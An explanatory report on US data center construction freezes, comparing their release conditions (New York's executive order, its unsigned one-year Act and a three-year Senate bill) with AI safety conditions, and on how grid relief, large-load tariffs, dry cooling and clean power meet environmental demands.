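# When a data center freeze ends: environmental release conditions and AI safety conditions

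## Construction freezes, compute caps and the conditions that end them

A construction freeze, or moratorium, is a temporary legal stop on building, expanding or permitting data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems. By late July 2026, at least 15 US states had considered a freeze and at least 100 local governments had approved one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Most supporters object to what data centers do to electricity bills, power grids, water and air. Some people would welcome a freeze because they think nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, and they want development to slow until somebody does. Both groups can support the same freeze, but they may disagree about when it should end.

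In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's power grid, citing reliability, and said that no project could move forward until the audit was complete. Requests to connect came to about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centers accounted for roughly 90 percent of the new requests, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). In September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving data center permits too, until the grid operator finished its review. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune story reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror, reports that the agency resumed work on permits in mid-November, after the governor's office told it that the operator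 had finished gathering information on community impacts. The operator's full findings were still weeks away, and the safety of the AI that the data centers would run had no bearing on the decision.

### Data centers, megawatts and training runs

An AI data center holds rows of racks of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips run hot. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, that less than half of the power goes to the chips and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest.

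Developers and regulators usually give a data center's size in megawatts, or millions of watts. This is the maximum rate at which the site can draw energy, which utilities have to plan for. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Seattle uses about 1.7 gigawatts at its peak, and Meta expects the first phase of one new data center to have the same capacity by early 2028.

Megawatts are also a rough guide to computing power. In mid-2026 the largest AI data center known to Epoch AI, an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and computing power equal to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a little under 1,600 watts per H100 equivalent, including cooling and everything else.

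During training, a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The largest run that Epoch AI then knew of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, around 40 percent of its peak speed, then 700,000 of them perform 2.8 × 10²⁰ per second and would finish a run of that size in about three weeks. A 25-megawatt site, the size at which several Ohio towns now ban data centers, can power about 16,000 H100s and would need two and a half years for the same run.

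So a limit on megawatts does affect training, and it may affect it more as runs grow. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* estimates that the largest training run so far drew a little over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. A company can get around the limits of a single site, though. Ostrovsky notes that developers could connect several data centers with fiber-optic cable and train one model across all of them.

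The link between megawatts and training is also loose because data centers do a great deal besides training. They run trained models to answer users, which is called inference. A free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes something like 100 trillion operations and 0.6 watt-hours of energy, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds, but ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026. Experiments also use a lot of computing. For the three developers that Ostrovsky charts, the final training run came to less than a quarter of research computing. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded AI developers together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A building permit sets how much power a site may have but usually not what its chips are used for, so a freeze on buildings affects chatbots, experiments and ordinary business software as well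 as the training of more capable models.

### Why some people want AI slowed

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. This is hard because developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals directly, so it may learn something slightly different from what they intended without their tests catching it. Such a mistake is a nuisance in a weak system, but the fear is that in a system more capable than the people overseeing it, the mistake could be catastrophic and there might be no chance to correct it.

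People who worry about alignment want to slow AI development mostly because they doubt that the methods for checking and correcting leading language models are keeping up with the models. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train these models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A freeze would help only if it lasted long enough and researchers used the time well, so how it ends matters a great deal to this argument.

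### What starts a freeze, what it stops and what ends it

A freeze or cap can be described by its trigger, scope and release condition. The trigger is what prompted officials to act, such as a surge in requests for grid connections or a dry reservoir. The scope is what they stopped or limited. The release condition is what must happen before the freeze or cap ends.

Data center freezes vary in scope. New York's governor paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, while voters in Hollis, Maine, were due to decide on 8 December 2026 on a freeze that starts at 2,500 square feet of data center area. Both leave existing data centers running, and their owners can still train any AI model those facilities can support. A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that may go into one AI model, so it would stop a very large training run in an existing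 data center but would not block a new data center. A conditional halt is a commitment, often by a company, to stop if a stated danger appears or a safeguard is missing, and to resume once the problem is fixed.

The release condition for a freeze often differs from its trigger. A county can freeze data center construction because its wells are low, then end the freeze with the wells just as low because the ordinance was written to last only a year.

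Release conditions come in five kinds. The examples here are invented.

- A date passes: a county issues no data center permits before 1 March 2028.
- Somebody completes a study: a state allows no new grid connections until its energy office reports on the risk of summer blackouts.
- A developer meets a standard: a city turns away any data center that cannot show it will cool its chips without drinking water.
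- A legislature enacts a law: a state bars new sites until lawmakers decide who pays for the extra power lines.
- An official decides: a governor holds up permits until satisfied that the grid can take the load.

These conditions differ widely in what must happen before a freeze ends. An end date arrives whether or not anyone has fixed anything. A study condition requires a finished report, and unless the drafters added another requirement, a report with bad findings ends the freeze just as a reassuring one would. A condition that requires a new law can be met by a weak law or a strong one. An official may decide to end the freeze because of good evidence or because of an election. Only a standard depends directly on a fact about the data center itself, and even then the result depends heavily on who does the measuring.

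Release conditions also differ in subject. An environmental condition concerns power supply, electricity bills, water, emissions, noise or land. A safety condition concerns whether more capable AI can be developed without catastrophe. Either can take any of the five forms. A legislature could halt large training runs until 2030, until a panel of scientists reports on the danger, or until a safety milestone is met, meaning a specified AI safety result that can be checked. The label "safety condition" is therefore a poor guide to how demanding a condition is. A halt with a fixed end date would expire even if alignment were still unsolved, just as a freeze imposed over water use can expire during a drought.

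A measure can combine several conditions, and when it ends depends on whether it requires just one of them or all of them. Suppose a county freezes construction for twelve months and commissions a study, which arrives in month nine. If the freeze lasts until the study is complete or the year is up, whichever comes first, building can resume in month nine. If both are required, building waits until month twelve. If the study instead takes two years, the "or" version still ends after twelve months, with the study unfinished, while the "and" version lasts another year. New York's pause can likewise last no more than one year, during which the state's environmental department is to identify possible new rules.

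### Who is asking for freezes, and until when

The largest organized demand for a national freeze in the United States comes from environmental and community groups. Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy organization, first called for one in October 2025. In December it sent Congress a letter with more than 230 co-signing organizations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth (Food & Water Watch, *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2025). The groups asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of new data centers "until adequate regulations can be enacted to fully protect our communities", families, health and the environment.

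Of the five kinds of condition, this one is about enacting rules. It is vague, because the signers did not say which regulations would be adequate or who would judge. The harms they listed suggest what they had in mind. The full letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), warned that a tripling of data centers in five years would take as much electricity as about 30 million households use and as much water as 18.5 million use. It also cited fossil fuels, rising electricity rates and an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The jobs warning is about AI itself and would apply however clean the power was. But the letter did not raise the danger of AI that its developers cannot control.

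The letter's signers said that the build-out of data centers had largely driven a 21.3 percent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024, which is more than the evidence clearly supports. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that states with growing demand tended to have lower average retail prices, and that states dense with data centers often saw smaller increases than the country as a whole. That may be changing. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states jumped 76 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to 25 percent of that increase to the build-out.

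By June 2026 the coalition had more than doubled. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported more than 520 signers of a second letter and described the target as new "hyperscale" (very large) data centers. The wording on when the freeze should end had hardly changed, judging by the passages quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026). The letter did not name a bill, although Food & Water Watch backs the federal moratorium bill announced in March, which does have a safety condition.

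The signers seem to disagree about what should end the freeze. In statements published with the June letter, a coordinator at the Pennsylvania branch of Physicians for Social Responsibility asked for a freeze until the full impacts "can be thoroughly evaluated", which seems to mean a study. An adviser at GreenLatinos wanted strong federal regulations first. Food & Water Watch's organizing director said the country should consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly, which might mean that no condition would be enough to end the freeze. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* makes a narrower proposal for a time-limited national freeze, so that states, local governments and utility commissions can pass their own rules.

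Voters have been at least as hostile to data centers as the campaigners. On 3 November 2026, the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Ballotpedia). The measures were in ten states, and 21 were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Newsweek). The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

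Other counts differ slightly. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026), who ran a separate tracker, found 47 measures on the same day and 46 wins for the restricting side, with a median vote of about 77 percent. Ballotpedia also counts 47, but for the whole year up to 13 November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The difference hardly matters here, since each count includes only one defeat.

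Few of these votes created a freeze. Ballotpedia counted 27 restrictive measures that passed. Of these, 17 were full or partial bans, which have no release condition and last until they are repealed. Only three were moratoriums, all in Maine and all for six months. A few others set a condition for going ahead. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and Perry, Ohio, requires financial guarantees from very large data centers that seek certain tax breaks. By contrast, the moratoriums that councils and county boards adopt on their own are mostly pauses while officials write development standards, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*.

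The reasons people give are mainly practical. In an October survey of 1,952 registered voters about their worries over data centers, 23 percent named higher electricity bills, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. Another 15 percent named harms from AI, a broad category that could include both lost jobs and catastrophe. OpenAI paid for the survey, so the results call for some caution, but Lundry interprets the local votes in much the same way, as a protest about the cost of living in which a data center was the one thing people could vote against.

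## What current freezes require before building can resume

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state with a statewide data center freeze, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The legislature had passed its own freeze, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, in early June, and an earlier Senate bill would have stopped large projects for at least three years. All three respond to similar worries about electricity, water and pollution, but they differ in how the freeze ends. The order's freeze ends when a state department finishes a study, the Act's would end on a set date, and the Senate bill's would have lasted until state agencies had written new rules.

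### What Executive Order 62 stops

The order covers data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. According to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk, facilities on the same or adjoining sites count together, so a developer could not avoid the order by splitting a 100-megawatt campus into three. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of pending requests to connect data centers to the state's grid in May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts from 2025.

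The state's environmental department must hold each covered project's applications for discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* gives wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits as examples. The hold applies to expansions as well as new sites. It does not apply to applications that the department had judged complete before 14 July, permits from local governments, or routine approvals such as registrations, which officials grant to anyone who meets fixed criteria. A 60-megawatt project that needs only zoning approval and a registration could therefore go ahead. Davis Polk describes this as a clear path forward for some future projects.

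Developers can also build smaller data centers. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can restructure a project to fall below 50 megawatts. A 49-megawatt site could power about 30,000 H100 chips, at roughly 1,600 watts each. Those chips could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over 15 months.

The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the exemption extends to Empire AI, the state's own consortium for academic AI research. This makes sense if the concern is the effect of large commercial sites on the grid, but it would be odd if the freeze were meant to slow AI research until it was made safe.

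### What ends the order's pause

The hold lasts until the Department of Public Service, which works with the state's utility regulator, submits a final generic environmental impact statement and a statement of its findings. A generic statement examines the effects of a class of projects instead of a single site. This one must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must take public comments and hold a hearing before finishing it.

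New York's pause lasts as long as the study does, and the order sets no deadline for the study, as Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out. Davis Polk warns applicants that the hold could last indefinitely. The pause is usually said to last at most one year, but the order contains no such limit. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported a delay of "up to one year", and Hochul has described the process as taking about that long. The order's twelve-month deadline applies to a separate report on whether the state should change its rules on water withdrawals.

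The hold would end once the department finished its study, even if the study concluded that new data centers would badly strain the water supply. Each project would still need its permits, and Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* predicts that agencies will use the study when they assess data centers' effects. Bad findings would affect projects only through those later decisions, which the order leaves open.

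Hochul also directed the Department of Public Service to publish a white paper by 12 February 2027 on how very large electricity users should connect to the grid. The department must also consider a Grid Acceleration Fund, which might have data centers pay up front for grid improvements and require them to support new clean power. Hochul plans to seek legislation in 2027 on tax breaks and on who pays for infrastructure. The hold on permits does not depend on any of this, so building could resume while the state is still debating the legislation if the study is finished first.

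The pause could also end if Hochul withdraws her executive order or agrees on a replacement with the legislature, or if a court intervenes. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several unsettled questions, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing in this way and whether developers who have already invested heavily have rights that the order cannot override.

### The argument over New York's study

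Because the study ends the freeze, the main dispute is now over what it will cover. In mid-September, the state released a draft list of subjects, called the scope, and gave the public 30 days to comment. The study cannot cover anything missing from the final scope, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for 120 days to comment and five public hearings.

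A local news report, *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), said the draft covered electricity customers, water supplies, air quality, noise and public health. Environmental groups thought it covered most of these too thinly. In early November, 24 groups told the regulator in a letter that the draft dealt mainly with the technical question of how data centers connect to the grid, according to Earthjustice's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law organization that signed the letter, also wanted the environmental and health departments to have defined roles, since air pollution and toxic exposure are outside a utility regulator's expertise.

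Later that month Earthjustice asked for a second technical conference, this time on renewable power. Earthjustice's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026) reports that speakers at the first conference, on 28 October, had assumed fossil fuels would supply new data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040.

These requests would probably lengthen the freeze if the state granted them, because each one adds work to the study. A narrower study is quicker to finish, so a state that wanted to resume permits early could ask fewer questions without weakening the release condition.

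### The Responsible Data Center Development Act

The legislature passed the Act on 4 June 2026. Advocates had sought a three-year ban, and the Assembly's speaker, Carl Heastie, called the Act a compromise (WAMC, *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The Act applies to data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, a threshold well below the order's.

The text published by the New York State Senate uses a date as its release condition. The Act would take effect as soon as it became law, and the environmental department could not issue a permit to a large data center until one year later. The ban also covers registrations and every other approval from the department, so it would block the routine approvals that the order still allows. Local permits are again unaffected, as are renewals of existing permits and projects already under construction when the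 Act takes effect.

The Act also requires an environmental impact report, but the department has up to 18 months to finish it, so the 12-month freeze could end six months before the report appears. Under the order, permits stay on hold until the study is finished. That hold would last six months longer than the Act's freeze if the study took 18 months, and six months less if it took only six.

The Act is more demanding about what happens after the freeze:

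- A developer must hold a public hearing at least three months before receiving a permit.
- Utilities must put large data centers in their own rate classes, so that other customers do not pay the costs of serving them, by June 2030.
- Data centers of 5 megawatts or more must get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040, with an independent check every year.
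- New large sites must pay for benefits to the host community, and for measures to prevent water shortages and pollution there.

Most of these requirements apply to developers and utilities, and few have to be met before permits can resume. If Hochul had signed the Act on 15 December 2026, for instance, permits could have resumed in December 2027, with the report due by June 2028 and the first renewable target still two years away. A developer might have held its public hearing during the freeze and received a permit as soon as the freeze ended.

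As of early December 2026, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the Act. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Inside Climate News, 2 December) that it had not yet reached the governor and that supporters were urging Hochul to sign. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, the law firm Hodgson Russ had predicted a veto by the end of the year, reasoning that Hochul had chosen the order instead. According to Foley & Lardner, a member of the governor's staff called the legislation complicated and the order the fastest way to act while negotiations continued.

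If Hochul signed the Act, a 60-megawatt project could face both freezes. It would have to wait for the Act's one-year freeze to end and, unless Hochul withdrew the order, for the order's study to finish. A 30-megawatt project would have to wait only for the Act's freeze to end.

### The three-year Senate bill

Senate Bill 9144, the stricter proposal, also set its threshold at 20 megawatts. The text published by the New York State Senate would have barred the state and all local governments from issuing any new permit to site, build or start operating a covered data center.

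The bill required two agencies to act before permits could resume. The environmental department would first complete an impact statement, no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law. It would allow 120 days for comments on the draft and hold a hearing in each of nine regions. It would then issue regulations, no sooner than three years after the bill took effect. The utility regulator would report on electricity and gas rates within 18 months and issue any further orders needed to protect other customers, also after at least three years. Permits could resume 90 days after the regulations came out, if the regulator had also done everything required of it.

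So the freeze would have lasted at least three years, even if the study had been quick, because the agencies could not issue their final rules early. If either agency had failed to finish its work, the freeze would have continued until the legislature changed the law.

This bill also came closest to requiring a result. The regulations had to aim "to the greatest possible extent" at minimizing energy use, pollution, noise and water consumption, and they had to require some renewable power. The regulator's orders had to ensure that data centers paid all the costs of serving them, including new power plants and transmission lines. Weak rules might not have met those terms, though a court might have had to decide. Permits would still have resumed 90 days after the rules appeared, before anyone could have known whether the rules had lowered electricity bills.

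### The New York texts compared

| Measure | Threshold | Stated grounds | Kind of release condition | Mention of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 62 (in force) | 50 megawatts | Grid costs, water, air quality, noise, host communities | Finished study, with no deadline | None in the law firms' accounts |
| Responsible Data Center Development Act (passed, unsigned) | 20 megawatts | Electricity, water, land, pollution, waste | Date, one year after taking effect | None in the sections on the freeze and its study |
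| Senate Bill 9144 (proposed) | 20 megawatts | Electricity rates, water, farmland, waste | New regulations and utility orders, then 90 days; at least three years in all | None in the release condition; one finding discusses AI hardware as waste |

Among other subjects, the Act would require the environmental department to report the temperature of the water that data centers discharge, the effect on prime farmland, and noise levels at regular intervals out to half a mile from each property line. The department would not have to report what the computers were doing. The Senate bill mentions artificial intelligence in a finding that the AI boom could produce up to 5 million tons of electronic waste a year by 2030, because companies replace the hardware every two to five years.

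New York regulates the most capable AI models through a separate law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Hochul signed (see JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*). Neither the order's pause nor the Act's freeze depends on whether developers comply with RAISE. Even if a developer's models had serious unsolved safety problems on the day the impact study came out, the hold on its data center permits would still end.

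None of the three release conditions requires anyone to measure a real-world improvement. A legislature could write one that did, for example by barring permits until the grid operator certified that the state had enough spare generating capacity for a summer peak. The Act does require an independent reviewer to check each data center's power supply every year against its renewable targets, but those targets are conditions for operating a data center and don't affect when the freeze ends.

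### Freezes and bans elsewhere

Maine's legislature passed a statewide freeze before New York's did. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped large projects for 18 months, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Mills objected that it did not exempt a project "that enjoys strong local support from its host community and region", according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*, which wrongly reported that Hochul had signed New York's Act. Mills's objection was to the freeze's scope, so a different release condition would not have answered it.

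Oregon paused permits in October 2026, and a freeze proposed in Virginia would last three years.

County freezes are often simpler. Inside Climate News reported that a Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026. If such a freeze has only an end date, it can expire before the county agrees on new development standards, and a developer may then be able to apply under the old ones.

Woodford County, Kentucky, has banned data centers permanently. The ban has no release condition, so a developer cannot end it by waiting for a study or offering cleaner power.

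## How clean power and cooling changes meet those requirements

Cleaner power and water-saving cooling would not by themselves end New York's pause, which lasts until a state department finishes its study. They matter more afterwards, when agencies decide on individual permits and lawmakers decide whether another freeze is needed. Where a government sets a standard for each data center, as Singapore did with energy efficiency when it reopened to new sites, a developer can comply by changing the design. Engineers know how to address most complaints about the grid, electricity bills, water and emissions, although some fixes take years and some make another problem worse.

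### Relieving the grid

A large new data center may need more power than the region's plants can supply during the busiest hours, which often come on hot summer afternoons, and more than the local lines and transformers can carry. New plants and lines would solve both problems, but they are slow to build. New transmission can take more than seven to ten years because of permitting and siting delays, according to Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026).

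Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas. Large gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, according to Utility Dive's *5 year waits and rising costs*. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that average turbine prices had risen from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. At the higher price, 140 megawatts of turbines would cost $420 million, not including spares for breakdowns. Reciprocating engines, which burn fuel in cylinders like truck engines, take one to three years to arrive but may produce more emissions per megawatt-hour, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*.

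Batteries help with short peaks. The site charges them when the grid has power to spare and runs partly on them when it doesn't. Suppose a 140-megawatt data center has to draw a quarter less from the grid for four hours on a hot evening. It needs a battery that can deliver 35 megawatts for four hours, or 140 megawatt-hours. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage, that costs $35 million, far less than the gas plant. But the battery would be empty after four hours, so it would help little in a week-long cold spell.

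The cheapest fix is to use less power at peak hours. If the same site cut its load by a quarter for 50 hours a year, its annual electricity use would fall by only about 0.14 percent. Training suits this fairly well, because engineers regularly save copies of a model as it trains and can restart from the latest one. Replies to users can't wait, though a company may be able to send the requests to a data center in another region. The main drawbacks are idle chips and lost time. The grid operator also has to be confident that the site will cut its load when asked, or it will plan for the full 140 megawatts.

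### Keeping the cost off other people's bills

When a utility builds a substation for a data center, it normally recovers the cost through its rates. If it spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay part of it, and they may also have to pay what remains if the data center closes early. Suppose a substation costs $60 million and the utility recovers $4 million a year for 15 years, ignoring interest. If the data center closes after five years, $40 million is still unrecovered.

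A large-load tariff is a separate set of prices and terms for very big customers. It can require a developer to pay for grid upgrades up front, or to make a minimum payment every year even if it uses less power than forecast. In the substation example, a 15-year minimum payment would make the developer responsible for the outstanding $40 million. A tariff mainly needs a regulator's approval, so it can take effect long before a new power plant is running.

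The largest operators have already promised to accept terms like these. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation, pay for all the power delivery upgrades their data centers require, and negotiate separate rates that they will pay whether or not they use the electricity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). By July, nearly 200 parties had signed, including Republican governors, developers and utilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge to prevent data center costs hitting households*.

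Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* points out that the pledge is not a regulation. Much therefore depends on the tariffs that states later approve. Microsoft had made a similar promise in January, saying it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. It also supports a proposed rate for "Very Large Customers" in Wisconsin. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals.

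Even a strict tariff may not stop bills from rising. It can cover the cost of the wires and substations built for a data center, but if demand in a region grows faster than supply, the wholesale price of power goes up for everyone. Countering that increase requires more supply or less demand. Microsoft says it has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the wholesale market that covers much of the Midwest, more than double what it now uses there.

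On-site generation can also make billing less fair. A data center that makes its own power buys less from the utility and may avoid the usual rates, which could leave other customers paying more of the cost of grid upgrades. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* attributes this worry to some utility and grid-planning analysts.

### Cooling with less water

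Two ratios describe how efficiently a data center uses energy and water:

- Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.2 for cooling, fans, pumps and electrical losses.
- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water the site uses for each kilowatt-hour of computing energy.

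*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes cooling as a series of loops that pass heat along. Air or liquid picks up heat from the chips and transfers it to a second loop, which often runs through a chiller, a large refrigeration machine. A final loop releases the heat outdoors. Many sites use a cooling tower for this last stage. The tower sprays warm water through moving air so that some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, which accounts for most of the water loss at these sites. A dry cooler releases heat without evaporation by blowing outside air over sealed pipes, as a car radiator does.

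The term "closed-loop" cooling can therefore mislead. The liquid that touches the chips may circulate in a sealed loop while a tower outside evaporates water all day. Masanet stresses that closed-loop does not mean zero-water. If a permit rule required only closed-loop cooling, a site that uses a lot of water could still qualify. A limit in litres of water per kilowatt-hour would be harder to evade.

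If the outdoor stage is also dry, the site uses very little cooling water after the first fill. Oracle (2026) describes a design in which tankers deliver the first fill and the loop then runs sealed, with rare top-ups. For a data center with 100 megawatts of computing, Masanet estimates that filling the main chilled-water loop takes between 468,000 and 1.5 million litres, about as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

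Dry cooling has usually needed more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in summer. Evaporation commonly cuts peak summer cooling power by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), but it uses the most water on the hottest days, when supplies are also under stress. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that the PUE of a site with dry coolers can be much higher at the summer peak than its annual average. A town that requires dry cooling to save water could therefore make its August power shortage worse.

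Newer chips may remove much of this conflict, because they can run on warmer coolant. Outside air can cool a liquid only if the air is colder than the liquid. If chips need coolant at 20°C, a dry cooler can't supply it on a 35°C afternoon, so the chiller has to run. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips accept water at up to 45°C, which a dry cooler can supply in air as hot as 40°C.

In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) simulated liquid cooling with weather data from 57 cities. With coolant at 49°C, dry coolers could work without chillers for at least 99.5 percent of the year in every climate zone. At 45°C, they could still do so on 77 percent of the world's land. Across all simulated climates and temperatures, the median PUE was 1.075 for dry cooling and 1.083 for evaporative cooling, and dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three quarters of cases.

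These results come from simulations of very efficient equipment, so an ordinary site would probably do worse, but they agree with operating data. The Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) compared working data centers in several climates and found that good design and careful operation affected efficiency more than the type of cooling did.

A site's PUE can improve while its total power use rises, which matters if a regulator relies on PUE. Chips waste more power when they run hotter, and that waste counts as computing energy. Suppose a site's computers draw 100 megawatts and everything else draws 8, for a PUE of 1.08. If warmer coolant cuts the 8 to 6 but raises the computers' draw to 103, the PUE falls to about 1.06 while total demand rises from 108 megawatts to 109. Zhang and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest PUE was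 often not the one with the lowest total energy use. With evaporative cooling, total energy use was lowest at 31°C in Hong Kong and at 21°C in San Francisco.

WUE leaves out the water that power plants use to make a site's electricity. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts direct water use by US data centers at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year and cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for their electricity in 2023. The second figure is much less certain. Masanet shows that one US estimate of hydroelectric power's water use can vary about twentyfold depending on how analysts count evaporation from reservoirs. Still, dry cooling that uses a lot of extra power can move water use from the data center to the power plant. In calculations for a site with evaporative cooling and a PUE of 1.2, *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) found dry cooling most attractive if PUE rose to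 no more than 1.5. Above about 1.8, the water savings shrank and the extra carbon emissions became large.

Cooling that uses less water can add little to a data center's costs. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites a switch to dry cooling in California that saved 12.9 million litres of water a month and raised total cost by 0.7 percent. In a two-year trial at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a hybrid of dry and evaporative cooling cut WUE (litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of IT energy) from 1.27 to 0.70 without using more energy.

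### What the operators have promised on water

Microsoft promises to use 40 percent less water per unit of computing across its own data centers by 2030. Its new AI design recirculates a cooling liquid and needs no drinking water for cooling. ITPro's *Data center water consumption is skyrocketing* reports that the company expects the design to cause a "nominal increase" in its annual energy use. Microsoft's chief executive has said that a new AI data center uses about as much water in a year as a restaurant. Critics told Uko (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually*, that this does nothing about water use at the more than 500 data centers Microsoft already runs.

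Google renewed its water commitments in November, including a plan to replenish more water than it consumes (Koley and Townsend, 2026, *Google’s water stewardship commitments for local communities*). In water-stressed areas it plans to favor air cooling or reclaimed wastewater, and it has committed more than $500 million to local water projects, according to WaterWorld's *Google expands water stewardship efforts*. When Google published similar guidelines in June, Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026) noted that none of the commitments was new.

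Replenishment means paying for projects such as leak repairs or restored wetlands and counting the water they save or return. Google's projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78 percent of the fresh water it consumed, according to Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. These projects can do real good, but a company-wide total doesn't show whether they help a particular town. If a data center draws on a town's wells in August, restoring a wetland in another river basin won't refill them. Microsoft promises to return water to the same districts it takes it from, which is a better standard, but a wetland that slowly refills an aquifer may still not help in a dry month.

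Outsiders can't always check the claims. Seven of the twenty largest operators publish no WUE figure, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a review funded by Amazon Web Services. Some of the others count all the water they take in and some count only what evaporates or is otherwise lost, so their figures are hard to compare. The figures are also averages over many sites, so a county that wanted to make water use a release condition would need readings from the data center it was deciding about.

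### Cutting emissions

The emissions from a data center's electricity depend on which power plants supply it. Many companies buy enough wind and solar power each year to match their total electricity use. A 140-megawatt site could do this with a 560-megawatt solar farm that produces, on average, a quarter of its maximum output. But the farm produces nothing at night, when the site still needs 140 megawatts, which may have to come from a gas plant.

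Hourly matching is stricter because the company has to buy clean power generated on the same grid and in the same hour as the electricity it uses. This usually means combining wind and solar with batteries and a steady source such as nuclear, geothermal or hydroelectric power. Running the whole site on batteries alone for four still, dark winter days would take 13,440 megawatt-hours of storage. At the assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $3.4 billion, nearly a hundred times as much as the battery for the hot evening.

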